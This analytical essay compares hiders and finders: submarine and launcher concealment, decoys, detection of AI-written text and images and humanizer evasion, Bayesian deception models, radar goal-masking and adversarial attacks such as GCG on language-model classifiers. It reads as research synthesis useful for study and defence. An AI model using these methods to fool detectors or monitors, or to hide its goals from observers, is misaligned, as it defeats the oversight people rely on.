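A working missile force has some physical properties that no design can eliminate. If a nuclear submarine's reactor produces 100 megawatts of heat, nearly all of it ends up in the sea, because only part of it becomes motion and friction with the water turns that motion back into heat. A moving submarine must also push water aside, and the road has to support a missile truck's weight.

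A trace that must exist may be too weak to measure. If a submarine travels at 5 meters a second and its 100 megawatts of heat spread through a wake 20 meters wide and 20 meters deep, the water warms by about a hundredth of a degree Celsius. Once the wake has spread to 200 by 200 meters, the warming is about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Natural temperature differences in the sea can easily be larger than that. The finder could try to average them out, but only until the wake disappears, and averaging helps less because temperatures at neighboring points are correlated.

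The water a submarine sets in motion is a better clue to its presence than the mass it displaces. A submarine floating at a constant depth weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it adds no mass to that part of the sea. A gravity sensor could respond only to the uneven distribution of mass inside the hull, and that effect fades very quickly with distance.

The physical floor limits how much a hider can gain from quieter designs, but it does not guarantee that a finder will succeed. A superintelligent engineer could remove most of the avoidable noise from a submarine. Further improvements would then be smaller, while the finder could keep gaining from better sensors. Over the long run, this favors the finder when it has to distinguish a single real object from an empty background.

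Decoys can help hide an object even when some of its traces cannot be removed. A truck filled with concrete and fitted with a heater can weigh as much as a launcher and give off as much heat, so the hider does not have to remove either trace from the real launcher. Each extra property that the finder can measure makes a convincing decoy more expensive, and the cost may eventually approach that of a real launcher.

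Data have no such floor. An AI could write exactly the sentence a person would have written, and the two would be the same string of letters, with no difference in heat or weight to find. In principle, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing could be zero. Researchers can test whether it is shrinking in practice.

### AI-generated text and images

Here the hider is the AI that produces a text or picture, and the finder is the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as language models improved, because better models would imitate human writing more closely. They had some evidence from GPT-2, an older language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In tests with four sizes of GPT-2, the estimated total variation distance between its output and web text fell as the model grew.

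By 2026, though, detection of ordinary AI writing had become very good. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models a single document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97 percent and flagged none of the human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75 percent for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026.

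Sadasivan's theorem is still correct, but its pessimistic conclusion about detection depended on AI writing becoming more like human writing. If a detector catches 97 percent of AI texts with almost no false alarms, the total variation distance between AI and human writing must be at least about 0.97 on those documents. Companies do not train their models only to imitate people, and each model has recognizable habits. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even when a newer model had written them.

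This is good evidence that a smarter finder does better, but weaker evidence about P(a, a), because Desai and colleagues tested detectors of increasing ability on the same collection of texts, and most of the AI writers were not trying to hide. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that anyone who builds a text detector can ask an AI for as many examples as they want. The finder therefore had an advantage over a navy, which cannot order recordings of its rival's submarines.

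When the hider does try to evade detection, detectors can miss nearly all AI text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for published articles. An earlier version of Pangram missed fewer than 3 percent of them, and another detector, GPTZero, missed about 15 percent. Neither wrongly flagged any original abstract from 2013–15. The researchers then ran the new abstracts, along with others that Gemini had only reworded, through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Afterward the two detectors caught about 4 percent or fewer of the AI texts. The study did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, and newer detectors might do better.

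A poor disguise can make detection easier. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly rewrote AI answers to sound more human, and the detectors separated them from human answers at least as well as before. The rewriting had added patterns typical of the small model. Heavier rewriting moved the scores toward the middle of the range, where the detectors are uncertain, and reduced the share of AI answers that one detector caught from 99.5 to 67.5 percent.

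*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) gives a theory of repeated rewriting. It proves an upper limit on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. This limit falls with each set of rewrites until it reaches a floor, which depends on how many samples of human writing guide the process. The largest part of the floor shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the hider needs about four times as many to halve it. The floor also rises with the number of possible texts, which is enormous for real essays. The theorem therefore guarantees little about them, but it shows that imitation requires a lot of data too.

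Longer texts are easier to detect, much as the theory predicts. Janga and Zhan measured how often three simple detectors recognized AI text at a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 10.5 percent of passages with 10 tokens (words or parts of words), 29 percent with 100 and 59 percent with 200. Assuming that evidence grows with the square root of length, the 200-token result implies about 11 percent at 10 tokens, which is nearly right, and 37 percent at 100, which is somewhat too high. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) also reports that its detector improved on three collections of texts as it read the first 64, 128 and 256 tokens of each text.

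Extra evidence can help a detector even when text has been disguised. In experiments with older models, Chakraborty and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15 percent, but detectors still improved with longer texts. When they gave a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is larger than the theory suggests for two independent samples, so it may partly reflect how they built the test.

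Image detection is less settled. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images for *WildAIGC-Bench*, all of which had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs. All ten specialized image detectors did worse on these images than their averages on other tests. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

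A detector can miss information that is present in an image. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that most earlier detectors were only 46 to 75 percent accurate on several collections of online images, probably because compression and editing had weakened the small traces they relied on. A new detector was 95 to 98 percent accurate on the same images. A hider that tests its fakes against today's detectors could therefore easily conclude that they are safe when a better detector could catch them. The data-processing inequality limits how much any detector can learn from an image, but nobody can tell how close current detectors are to that limit.

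Repeated observation has also exposed people who thought they were anonymous. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. It identified 55 percent of them from a single review, without searching the web. It also named the accounts behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The model had probably read a lot of these people's writing during training, and their habits had not changed. Rewriting a text with AI protected its author only partly, because clues in the content remained.

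## Whether a finder as intelligent as the hider can still be deceived

Averaging many readings exposes a hidden object only if the finder knows how those readings come about. A clever hider can undermine that knowledge by working out how the finder will interpret each piece of evidence, then choosing what to let it see. Whether this succeeds depends mainly on how well the finder understands the hider's methods. A finder that has a correct model of the hider's behavior and updates its own beliefs by Bayes's rule can't be misled on average. At worst, it ends up with its prior, the beliefs it held before it saw the evidence.

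### What a correct model guarantees

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how one party can influence another by choosing what information it receives. It starts from the fact that, under Bayes's rule, the receiver's new belief, averaged over everything it might see, equals its prior. If some possible evidence would lower a finder's belief that a site is real, other possible evidence must raise it.

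On average, the finder's belief also moves toward the truth. Suppose its prior that a site is real is p, and its belief after seeing the evidence is q. Over the cases in which the site is real, q averages

(average of q² over all cases) / p.

Suppose p is the prior probability that a site is real, and q is the probability the finder assigns after seeing the evidence. Since q averages p, the average of q² is at least p². When the site is real, the finder's average belief is the average of q² divided by p, which is therefore at least p. A hider may get lucky once, but no policy of deception can push a well-informed finder's average belief in a real site below the prior.

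A hider can still influence what such a finder does. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor must report the result of an investigation honestly but may choose its design, and picks one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She correctly believes that each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent. She rules correctly in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

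A hider could use the same method. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 suspected missile sites are real, and an attacker fires only at sites that are more likely than not to be real. If all the sites look alike, the attacker fires at all 100 and destroys 60 launchers. If the hider instead reveals 20 launchers and keeps the other 40 indistinguishable from the 40 decoys, each of the remaining 80 sites has a 50 percent chance of being real. The attacker doesn't fire at them, so 40 launchers survive even though the attacker has no false beliefs.

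The hider can gain by showing evidence to a finder that understands its strategy, because the finder dislikes wasting warheads as much as it dislikes missing launchers, while the hider cares only about its launchers. If their interests were exactly opposed, the hider could never gain this way and would do best to reveal nothing. The finder could always ignore the evidence, so seeing it could not make the finder worse off on average.

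Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver knows how the sender chose the evidence, whereas a state hiding missiles does not publish its deception plan. But they also prove that the sender gains at least as much under their assumptions as in any other communication game with the same players. Lying or keeping secrets therefore gives the hider no additional advantage over a finder that has correctly worked out its strategy. Little (2023), a review of formal models of persuasion, describes the target in these models as fully rational, meaning it understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes's rule. Superintelligence should make the updating almost perfect, but understanding the strategy also takes information about the rival, which intelligence alone does not supply.

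The two sides may also start with different beliefs. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give conditions under which the sender can gain from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even if it could gain nothing when both sides started with the same one. Suppose a hider is 90 percent sure that its new camouflage works, while the finder thinks the chance is 50 percent. If a public test will settle the question, the hider expects the finder's belief to rise to 90 percent on average, while the finder expects it to stay at 50 percent on average. The guarantee that the finder's belief won't change on average therefore holds only under the finder's own model, and protects the finder in practice only if that model is right.

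### Ten sites and one launcher

Accurate evidence can harm a finder whose model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about how evidence arises leave out or misstate what is really happening. This happened in the earlier example of launchers sent out without their escorts. Suppose one of ten sites holds a real launcher and the other nine hold decoys. The finder thinks a real site looks hot to an infrared camera with probability 0.9 and a decoy does with probability 0.2. The hider heats every decoy and cools the real site.

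A hot reading multiplies a site's weight by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A cold reading multiplies it by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The finder's belief in the real site falls from 10 percent to

0.125 / (9 × 4.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.3 percent,

and its belief in each decoy rises to about 11 percent. An attacker with nine warheads would destroy the nine decoys and miss the launcher, whereas an attacker who chose nine sites at random would have a 90 percent chance of hitting it.

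The result changes if the finder thinks the hider might do this. Nine hot sites out of ten would be extremely unusual if the finder's original assumptions were right, so even a slight suspicion is enough to expose the trick. But a more careful hider could cool the real site and heat only two random decoys, since the finder expects to see two or three hot sites anyway. The table shows the probability the finder gives to the real site after each trick, depending on how likely it thought that trick was beforehand.

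| Finder's prior probability of the trick | Belief in the real site, nine decoys heated | Belief in the real site, two decoys heated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 4.3% |
| Certain | 100% | 12.5% |

The crude trick is more misleading if the finder suspects nothing, but it reveals the launcher's location to a finder that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trick. The same suspicion barely changes the modest trick's effect. Even a finder certain that the modest trick is being used knows only that the launcher is at one of the eight cold sites. A hider could remove this clue by choosing the two heated sites at random from all ten, including the real one. A finder that knew the whole plan would then still give the real site a 10 percent chance.

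Expecting a trick can also backfire. If the finder is certain that the only cold site is the real one, the hider can cool a decoy instead, and the finder will be certain that the decoy is real.

Radar provides a practical example of a finder whose model includes the hider's trick. In a method called range gate pull-off, an aircraft records a radar's pulses and sends them back with a growing delay, so that a false echo seems to move away behind it. If the gap grows by 50 meters a second, it reaches 3 kilometers in a minute. The aircraft then switches off the false echo, and the radar has to start its search again. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a tracking program that allows for such echoes. The program considers several explanations of the readings at once and estimates how far the false echo has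 moved from the target. In the simulation, it corrected the error, while a tracker that allowed only for ordinary false alarms followed the false echo.

The new tracker's model was not exactly right, because it assumed that an attack could produce any number of false echoes at a time, while the simulated attacker produced at most one. So a finder may need only a roughly correct model of a trick. But Calatrava and colleagues did give the tracker the right kind of trick to look for. They also left out false echoes that move toward the radar, which researchers generally consider impractical against radars that keep changing their pulses.

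### Deception that leaves clues

Deception can leave clues; simulated mouse movements, for instance, may follow patterns that a human hand would not. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds such clues to the signaling game, in which a sender with private information sends a message and a receiver decides how to act on it. In the paper's version, a detector raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and with probability α if it is true.

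The main example is a computer network with real systems and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to catch intruders. The defender is the hider, and the intruder is the finder. Real systems normally look busy and honeypots look idle, but the defender can run programs that make either one look like the other. The intruder wants to attack real systems and avoid honeypots. Its detector notices 90 percent of disguises and wrongly flags 30 percent of undisguised machines.

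At equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The attacker can never tell a machine's type with certainty from its appearance, because the defender could then gain by swapping how honeypots and real machines look. With the payoffs in the example, the equilibrium depends on how common honeypots are.

| Share of honeypots | Defender | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19% | Makes all machines look alike | Attacks every machine and ignores alarms |
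| 19% to 67% | Disguises some machines at random | Uses both appearances and alarms |
| Above 67% | Makes all machines look alike | Leaves every machine alone and ignores alarms |

Game theorists call the top and bottom rows pooling equilibria and the middle row a partially separating equilibrium. If 28 percent of the machines are honeypots, the defender makes about 53 percent of the honeypots look busy and about 9 percent of the real systems look idle. The intruder trusts appearances when there is no alarm, but acts against them five times in six when there is an alarm.

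In this middle range, the intruder judges each machine correctly with probability β/(α + β), or 75 percent, whatever the defender does. The formula applies when α and β sum to more than 1. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the defender cannot change the intruder's expected result by departing from the defender's equilibrium strategy. A more devious defender would therefore gain nothing unless it also made its disguises harder to notice. A better detector, with β at 0.99 and α at 0.10, would raise the intruder's accuracy to about 91 percent.

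How often the defender disguises its machines depends partly on how the intruder sets its detector. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the intruder. In the middle range, the defender then disguises 25 percent of its machines against a detector with a detection rate (β) of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate (α) of 0.3. It disguises 75 percent against a more cautious detector, with β at 0.7 and α at 0.1. The intruder is right 75 percent of the time in both cases. The meaning of a machine's appearance depends on what the two sides expect of each other, so an intruder that assumed the wrong convention would misread it.

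The defender sometimes benefits when the intruder has a better detector. When 10 percent of systems are honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every system. An intruder with a good detector acts on its alarms, so it leaves alone some real systems that were flagged by mistake. Pawlick and colleagues suggest that defenders should not always remove every clue to their deception, because visible clues can deter an attack.

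*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) explains that neither player in the model controls the chance that the detector raises an alarm. In practice, hiders try to lower β and finders try to raise it. If both are superintelligent, the most important question is what α and β will be. The model cannot predict this, though it gives the finder's accuracy once both values are known.

The finder also has to know these rates. Suppose the intruder keeps using the strategy for a detector that notices 90 percent of disguises, but the defender has secretly improved the disguises so that they trigger alarms only 30 percent of the time, as often as undisguised machines do. If the defender now disguises every machine, the intruder will be right only 25 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The strategy protects the intruder against any pattern of lying only if the intruder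 is right about how well its detector works.

### Reasoning one step further

An intelligent hider also thinks about what the finder expects, and the finder can think about that in turn. Psychologists call the ability to reason about another's beliefs and intentions theory of mind. Level-k models are a simple mathematical version of this reasoning. A level-0 player ignores its opponent, and a player at any higher level k makes the best reply to an opponent at level k − 1. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to one vehicle chasing another through unpredictable wind. Its level-0 players move at random, and each player has a maximum level.

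A simpler example shows how the outcome depends on the players' levels. A hider can leave a launcher in woods or on open ground, and a finder can search only one of them. Suppose the level-0 hider and the level-0 finder both choose the woods because that is the obvious hiding place. The rule then determines what players at the other levels choose.

| Level of both sides | Hider chooses | Finder searches | Result |
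|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Woods | Woods | Found |
| 1 | Open ground | Woods | Hidden |
| 2 | Open ground | Open ground | Found |
| 3 | Woods | Open ground | Hidden |
| 4 | Woods | Woods | Found |

A player exactly one level above its opponent always wins, because its assumption about the opponent is correct. At equal levels, each player wrongly assumes the other is one level lower, and the winner changes each time both move up a level. P(a, a) would then alternate between 1 and 0 without any trend.

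Thinking much further ahead than the opponent can be as bad as thinking too little. A level-2 finder searches the open ground and misses a level-0 hider, who never considered leaving the woods. The finder therefore needs to know the hider's level, and Guan and colleagues propose that each player infer the other's level from its movements. Their basic method assumes that levels stay fixed, which a hider could exploit by acting like a low-level player for years in peacetime and changing its behavior in a crisis.

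A mixed strategy, here a fair coin toss between the woods and the open ground, ends the cycle. Two superintelligences would probably see this quickly in such a small game. Level-k reasoning therefore matters most when players have limited ability, or when a game is too complicated for even a very capable AI to work out the equilibrium, so it has to guess how its opponent simplifies the problem.

### Inferring what the finder believes and wants

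Deceiving a finder would be easier if the hider knew what the finder currently believed. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) shows how a drone could estimate the beliefs of a radar that is tracking it. The radar measures the drone's position with some error, updates its belief and then acts, for example by adjusting its beam. The drone knows its own path and can imperfectly observe the radar's actions. From these, it can estimate the radar's belief about the drone's position and the accuracy of the radar's measurements. It can also choose maneuvers that make the radar's responses more informative.

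This kind of inference is slow. The hider has to form a belief about another side's belief, with errors at both stages. According to Krishnamurthy, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3) after n observations, compared with 1/n in ordinary tracking. Cutting the variance to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many observations instead of 10 times.

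The hider's model of the finder can also be wrong. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) notes that earlier methods assumed either a system with a finite number of states or a linear one with bell-shaped random errors. A planner like Geist's fog-of-war machine would need a much more general method to predict how a superintelligent finder would interpret a staged scene.

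The drone may also want to know the radar's goals, such as which targets it cares about most. If it learned them, it could predict what the radar would neglect and jam it more effectively. The method comes from economics, where researchers infer what shoppers want from what they buy at different prices. The drone's maneuvers serve as prices, because they change how much effort each kind of tracking costs, and the radar's responses serve as purchases. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, some consistent goal explains the responses if and only if there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of rounds k and s,

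φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (cost of response s − cost of response k, both at the prices of round k).

Here φₖ is the utility of the radar's response in round k, and λₖ is the utility of a little extra budget in that round. If response s was within budget in round k and the radar chose something else, s cannot have a higher utility than the response it chose. A computer can check all the inequalities quickly. The test finds the whole set of goals that fit the radar's behavior, not a single goal.

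The radar can respond by hiding its goals, so the finder becomes a hider too. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, developed a way to do this:

1. The radar calculates its best response in each round.
2. It measures by what margin its true goal passes the drone's test.
3. It chooses how far to reduce that margin.
4. It looks for the set of responses that achieves the reduction with the least loss of tracking performance.

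The true goal then only just fits the evidence, so the drone has little reason to prefer it to other goals. In simulations with 50 rounds, the radar could largely hide its goal by giving up a little performance. In a test of two goals, hiding one required deviations about ten times smaller than hiding the other. When the drone's observations are noisy and the radar cares only about secrecy, the radar responds identically whatever the drone does. This reveals nothing about its goal, but the radar no longer adapts to its target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) adds that the optimization problem is so hard that a computer can be sure only of finding a solution better than others close to it. A more capable AI might therefore find disguises that sacrifice less performance.

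*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes diversionary deception, which leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about a system's goal, from targeted deception, which leads it to a specific one. In the radar example, targeted deception could make the drone prepare for a goal the radar does not have.

All these results are weaker evidence about equal opponents than they may seem, because Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the drone does not know the radar is masking its goal. They leave the case where the drone does know to future work. Such a drone could look more closely at goals that barely pass the test, just as the suspicious finder in the ten-site example looks at the cold site. The radar would then need to vary its disguises unpredictably, and it might have to give up more performance than in the simulations.

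### Whether superintelligence removes wrong assumptions

A more intelligent finder would correct many misspecified models, but its remaining errors would probably be in places that are harder to check. A superintelligent finder could better notice when its assumptions do not fit the evidence. In the ten-site example, the finder's original model gives a chance of only about 1 in 60,000 that exactly nine sites look hot, so a finder that saw nine hot sites should doubt the model before trusting its conclusion. The same check fails against the hider who heats two decoys, because the model gives a chance of about 30 percent that exactly two sites look hot. An equally intelligent hider would look for tricks that pass such checks.

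A finder that simulates the hider could also build the best decoys it can, test its detectors on them and estimate how often the decoys would trigger an alarm. Equal intelligence helps here, because a finder with weaker AI could not make decoys as good as its rival's. But the estimate would be wrong if the rival's decoys depended on a material, captured sensor or software that the finder did not know about. Experiments with language models can measure both sides' success when neither has such secrets, so they are only a rough substitute for a real contest.

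If the finder cannot tell which evidence to trust, it can ignore everything the hider can fake. In the ten-site example, it can ignore temperature, search one site at random and find the launcher one time in ten, whatever the hider heats or cools. Evidence that the hider cannot alter, such as the weight of a truck on a road, could raise that chance. But the one-in-ten chance depends on there being ten sites and on one of them holding the launcher, and the hider could have deceived the finder about that too.

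The appendices to Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* address Bayesian deception and opponents who disagree about what kinds of things exist. Such a disagreement can defeat a finder whose reasoning is otherwise perfect. Suppose the finder believes that launchers exist only at land sites, but the hider has put the launcher in a shipping container on a cargo ship. The finder gives the ship a probability of zero, and Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero. The probabilities it assigns to the ten land sites will still add up to 100 percent, no matter how many times it searches them without success.

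A careful finder would reserve some probability for "somewhere I have not thought of". Suppose it starts with 1 percent there and 99 percent on the ten sites, and searching a site that has a launcher finds it 90 percent of the time. If the finder searches all ten sites and finds nothing, the reserved probability rises to about 9 percent. It rises to about 50 percent after a second failed round and 91 percent after a third. The finder has then learned that its list is probably incomplete, but not whether to look on a ship, in a mine or in a warehouse.

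A superintelligent finder could think of more hiding places and work out what traces each would leave. An equally intelligent hider would look for places the finder had missed, and it would need only one, so it has the advantage when there are many possibilities. That advantage is smaller if every workable hiding place leaves the same trace, such as radiation from the warhead or radio contact with commanders. The finder could then search for that trace without knowing what kind of object it was looking for.

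## Whether camouflage or detection gains more from added computing power

A finder that knows which trace to look for still needs software to recognize it, and a hider can design its camouflage to fool that software. Computer scientists have studied this contest for more than a decade, first with image classifiers and later with language models. They can give either side more computing power and count how often it wins. In their terms, the hider is the attacker, who alters an input to make a classifier err, and the finder is the defender, who runs the classifier.

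### Following the gradient

A classifier turns an image into a score for each possible label. To train it, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each of the classifier's internal weights would change its error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the gradient for the image's pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong.

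The usual attack repeats one step several times:

new image = old image + α × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image).

After each step, the attacker reduces any change to a pixel that exceeds a set limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) limits the total change in each color value to 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent, and uses steps of 2/255.

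Such small changes work because there are thousands of them and they all push in the same direction. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 color values in a 32-by-32-pixel image by a weight and add the results. If every weight has a size of 0.01, moving every value by about 3 percent in the harmful direction changes the total by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.02. A classifier that copes well with noise can therefore fail completely against an opponent. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network labels 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly and none of the altered ones.

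Adversarial training is the standard defense:

1. The defender attacks its own training images, using the gradient of the current classifier.
2. It trains the classifier to give the altered images their correct labels.
3. It attacks the improved classifier, which has different weaknesses, and trains again.

In effect, the defender looks for the weights that limit the attacker's best result as much as possible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that when each attack has ten steps, a round of training takes about nine times as much computing power as usual.

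### When both sides double their computing power

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied that question in language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned two families of models into classifiers. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

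The six classification tasks were recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two AI conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. A seventh test measured whether models refuse harmful requests. Of these, spam filtering is the closest to hiding and finding. The attacker adds a short string of mostly meaningless text to an email so that the filter misjudges it. The researchers attacked ordinary emails as well as spam, so a successful attack could cause either a false alarm or a missed detection.

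The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack uses the gradient only to suggest promising replacements, then tries them and keeps the best. This requires full access to the classifier. Two weaker attacks do not use the gradient. BEAST builds the added text token by token, and the other tries random tokens. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong afterward.

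Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training made much more difference than model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size.

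Howe and colleagues measured each side's compute in arithmetic operations. Defense compute covers all of adversarial training, including the operations used to generate the attacks to train on. Attack compute covers the attack on a single input. For each amount of defense compute, they found how much attack compute was needed to reach a 2 percent success rate. They then plotted attack compute against defense compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope was below 1 for every model size.

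A slope of s means that

attack compute needed ∝ (defense compute)ˢ.

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and each side starts with one unit of computing power, just enough for the attacker to succeed 2 percent of the time.

| Computing power of each side | Attack compute needed for 2% success | Attacker's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 2 | 2 times what it needs |
| 16 | 4 | 4 times what it needs |

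Each time both sides double their computing power, the compute the attacker needs rises by only about 41 percent, so its surplus grows. If its odds of success are proportional to the compute it spends, a fourfold surplus would raise its success rate from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent and lower the finder's, P(a, a), from 98 percent to about 92.5 percent. With a slope of 1, meaning that the attacker's requirement also doubles, neither side would gain, and with a steeper slope the finder would.

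For a model of fixed size, added computing power favored the hider, in this case the attacker. The slope shows which way the balance moves, but not which side is ahead. A defender does adversarial training once, while an attacker must use more computing power for every input. The threshold of 2 percent success for the attacker also suits a spammer, who can send another email after a failure, much better than a state hiding missiles. If only 2 percent of a country's camouflage worked, the finder would locate nearly all of its launchers.

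The defenders also knew which attack was coming, and they did worse when it changed. Classifiers trained against text added at the end of an email gained little protection against text added at the beginning, whatever their size. When the text was added 90 percent of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones kept less. However, training against the GCG attack did protect models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack.

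### Larger models as finders

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. For the same amount of defense compute, a larger classifier typically required more compute to attack. A defender can therefore raise the attack compute required by moving to a larger model, and this can matter more than how quickly that requirement rises with defense compute for any single model.

Suppose a defender uses 100 times as much computing power to train a small model. With a slope of 0.5, attacks would then need 10 times as much. The same 100-fold increase for a larger model might make attacks need 200 times as much, so the attacker's computing needs would grow faster than the defender's. Howe and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually if the trend continues, but they did not observe this at any model size they tested.

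Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used public data to measure how the compute needed for defense grows with model size. This is the compute a model needs to keep a fixed-length GCG attack from succeeding more than 10 percent of the time. The analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. Canale chose the method and the decision rule before looking at the results.

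The compute required for defense grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much defense compute. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so originally training the larger model took ten times as much compute. Defense compute fell from about 0.3 percent of the original training compute for the smallest model to about 0.03 percent for the largest. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the data for comparing word lengths were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

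This is compatible with a slope below 1, because that slope describes more training for a model of fixed size, while Canale's exponent compares models of different sizes. An attack of fixed length also takes ten times as much compute against a model ten times larger, because the attacker has to run the defender's model at every step. Together, the two results suggest that moving to larger models increases the attacker's compute needs faster than the defender's.

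However, a hider might avoid that extra computation by designing its disguise against a smaller classifier and hoping that it also works on the larger one. Canale also kept the length and method of the attack fixed, but an equally capable hider would improve both. Another weakness is that the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. Canale thinks this probably made the small models seem to need more computing power to defend, and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

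The result also depends on what the defender trains against. When the training used only random tokens, no model of any size reached the 10 percent target against GCG. So the reanalysis is fairly good evidence that resisting one known attack takes relatively less computing power as models grow. It does not show whether a superintelligent finder would beat a superintelligent hider, and even its largest classifier was tiny by 2026 standards.

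A finder can also use extra computing power when it examines an image, instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with models that read both images and text. Extra computation made some models harder to fool, but it did little for a model with only light adversarial training until the researchers weakened the attack. Extra computation on a suspicious image therefore seems to help most when the finder has already learned to handle similar ones.

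### Where image classifiers level off

The most widely used test of resistance to adversarial examples is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color images in ten categories, such as horses, ships and trucks. Progress on it has been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 classifiers for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and found that accuracy on altered images grew only in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise accuracy from 60 percent to about 63 percent.

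Bartoldson and colleagues used computing power more efficiently. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million artificial images, and measured how accuracy depended on network size and on the number and quality of the images. They used these results to train a network that labeled 73.71 percent of altered images correctly, about 3 percentage points above the previous record. But their formulas predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

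To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that still fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

| Result for the altered image | Images |
|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, but the image still shows its original object | 1,902 |
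| Network wrong, and the image no longer clearly shows it | 727 |

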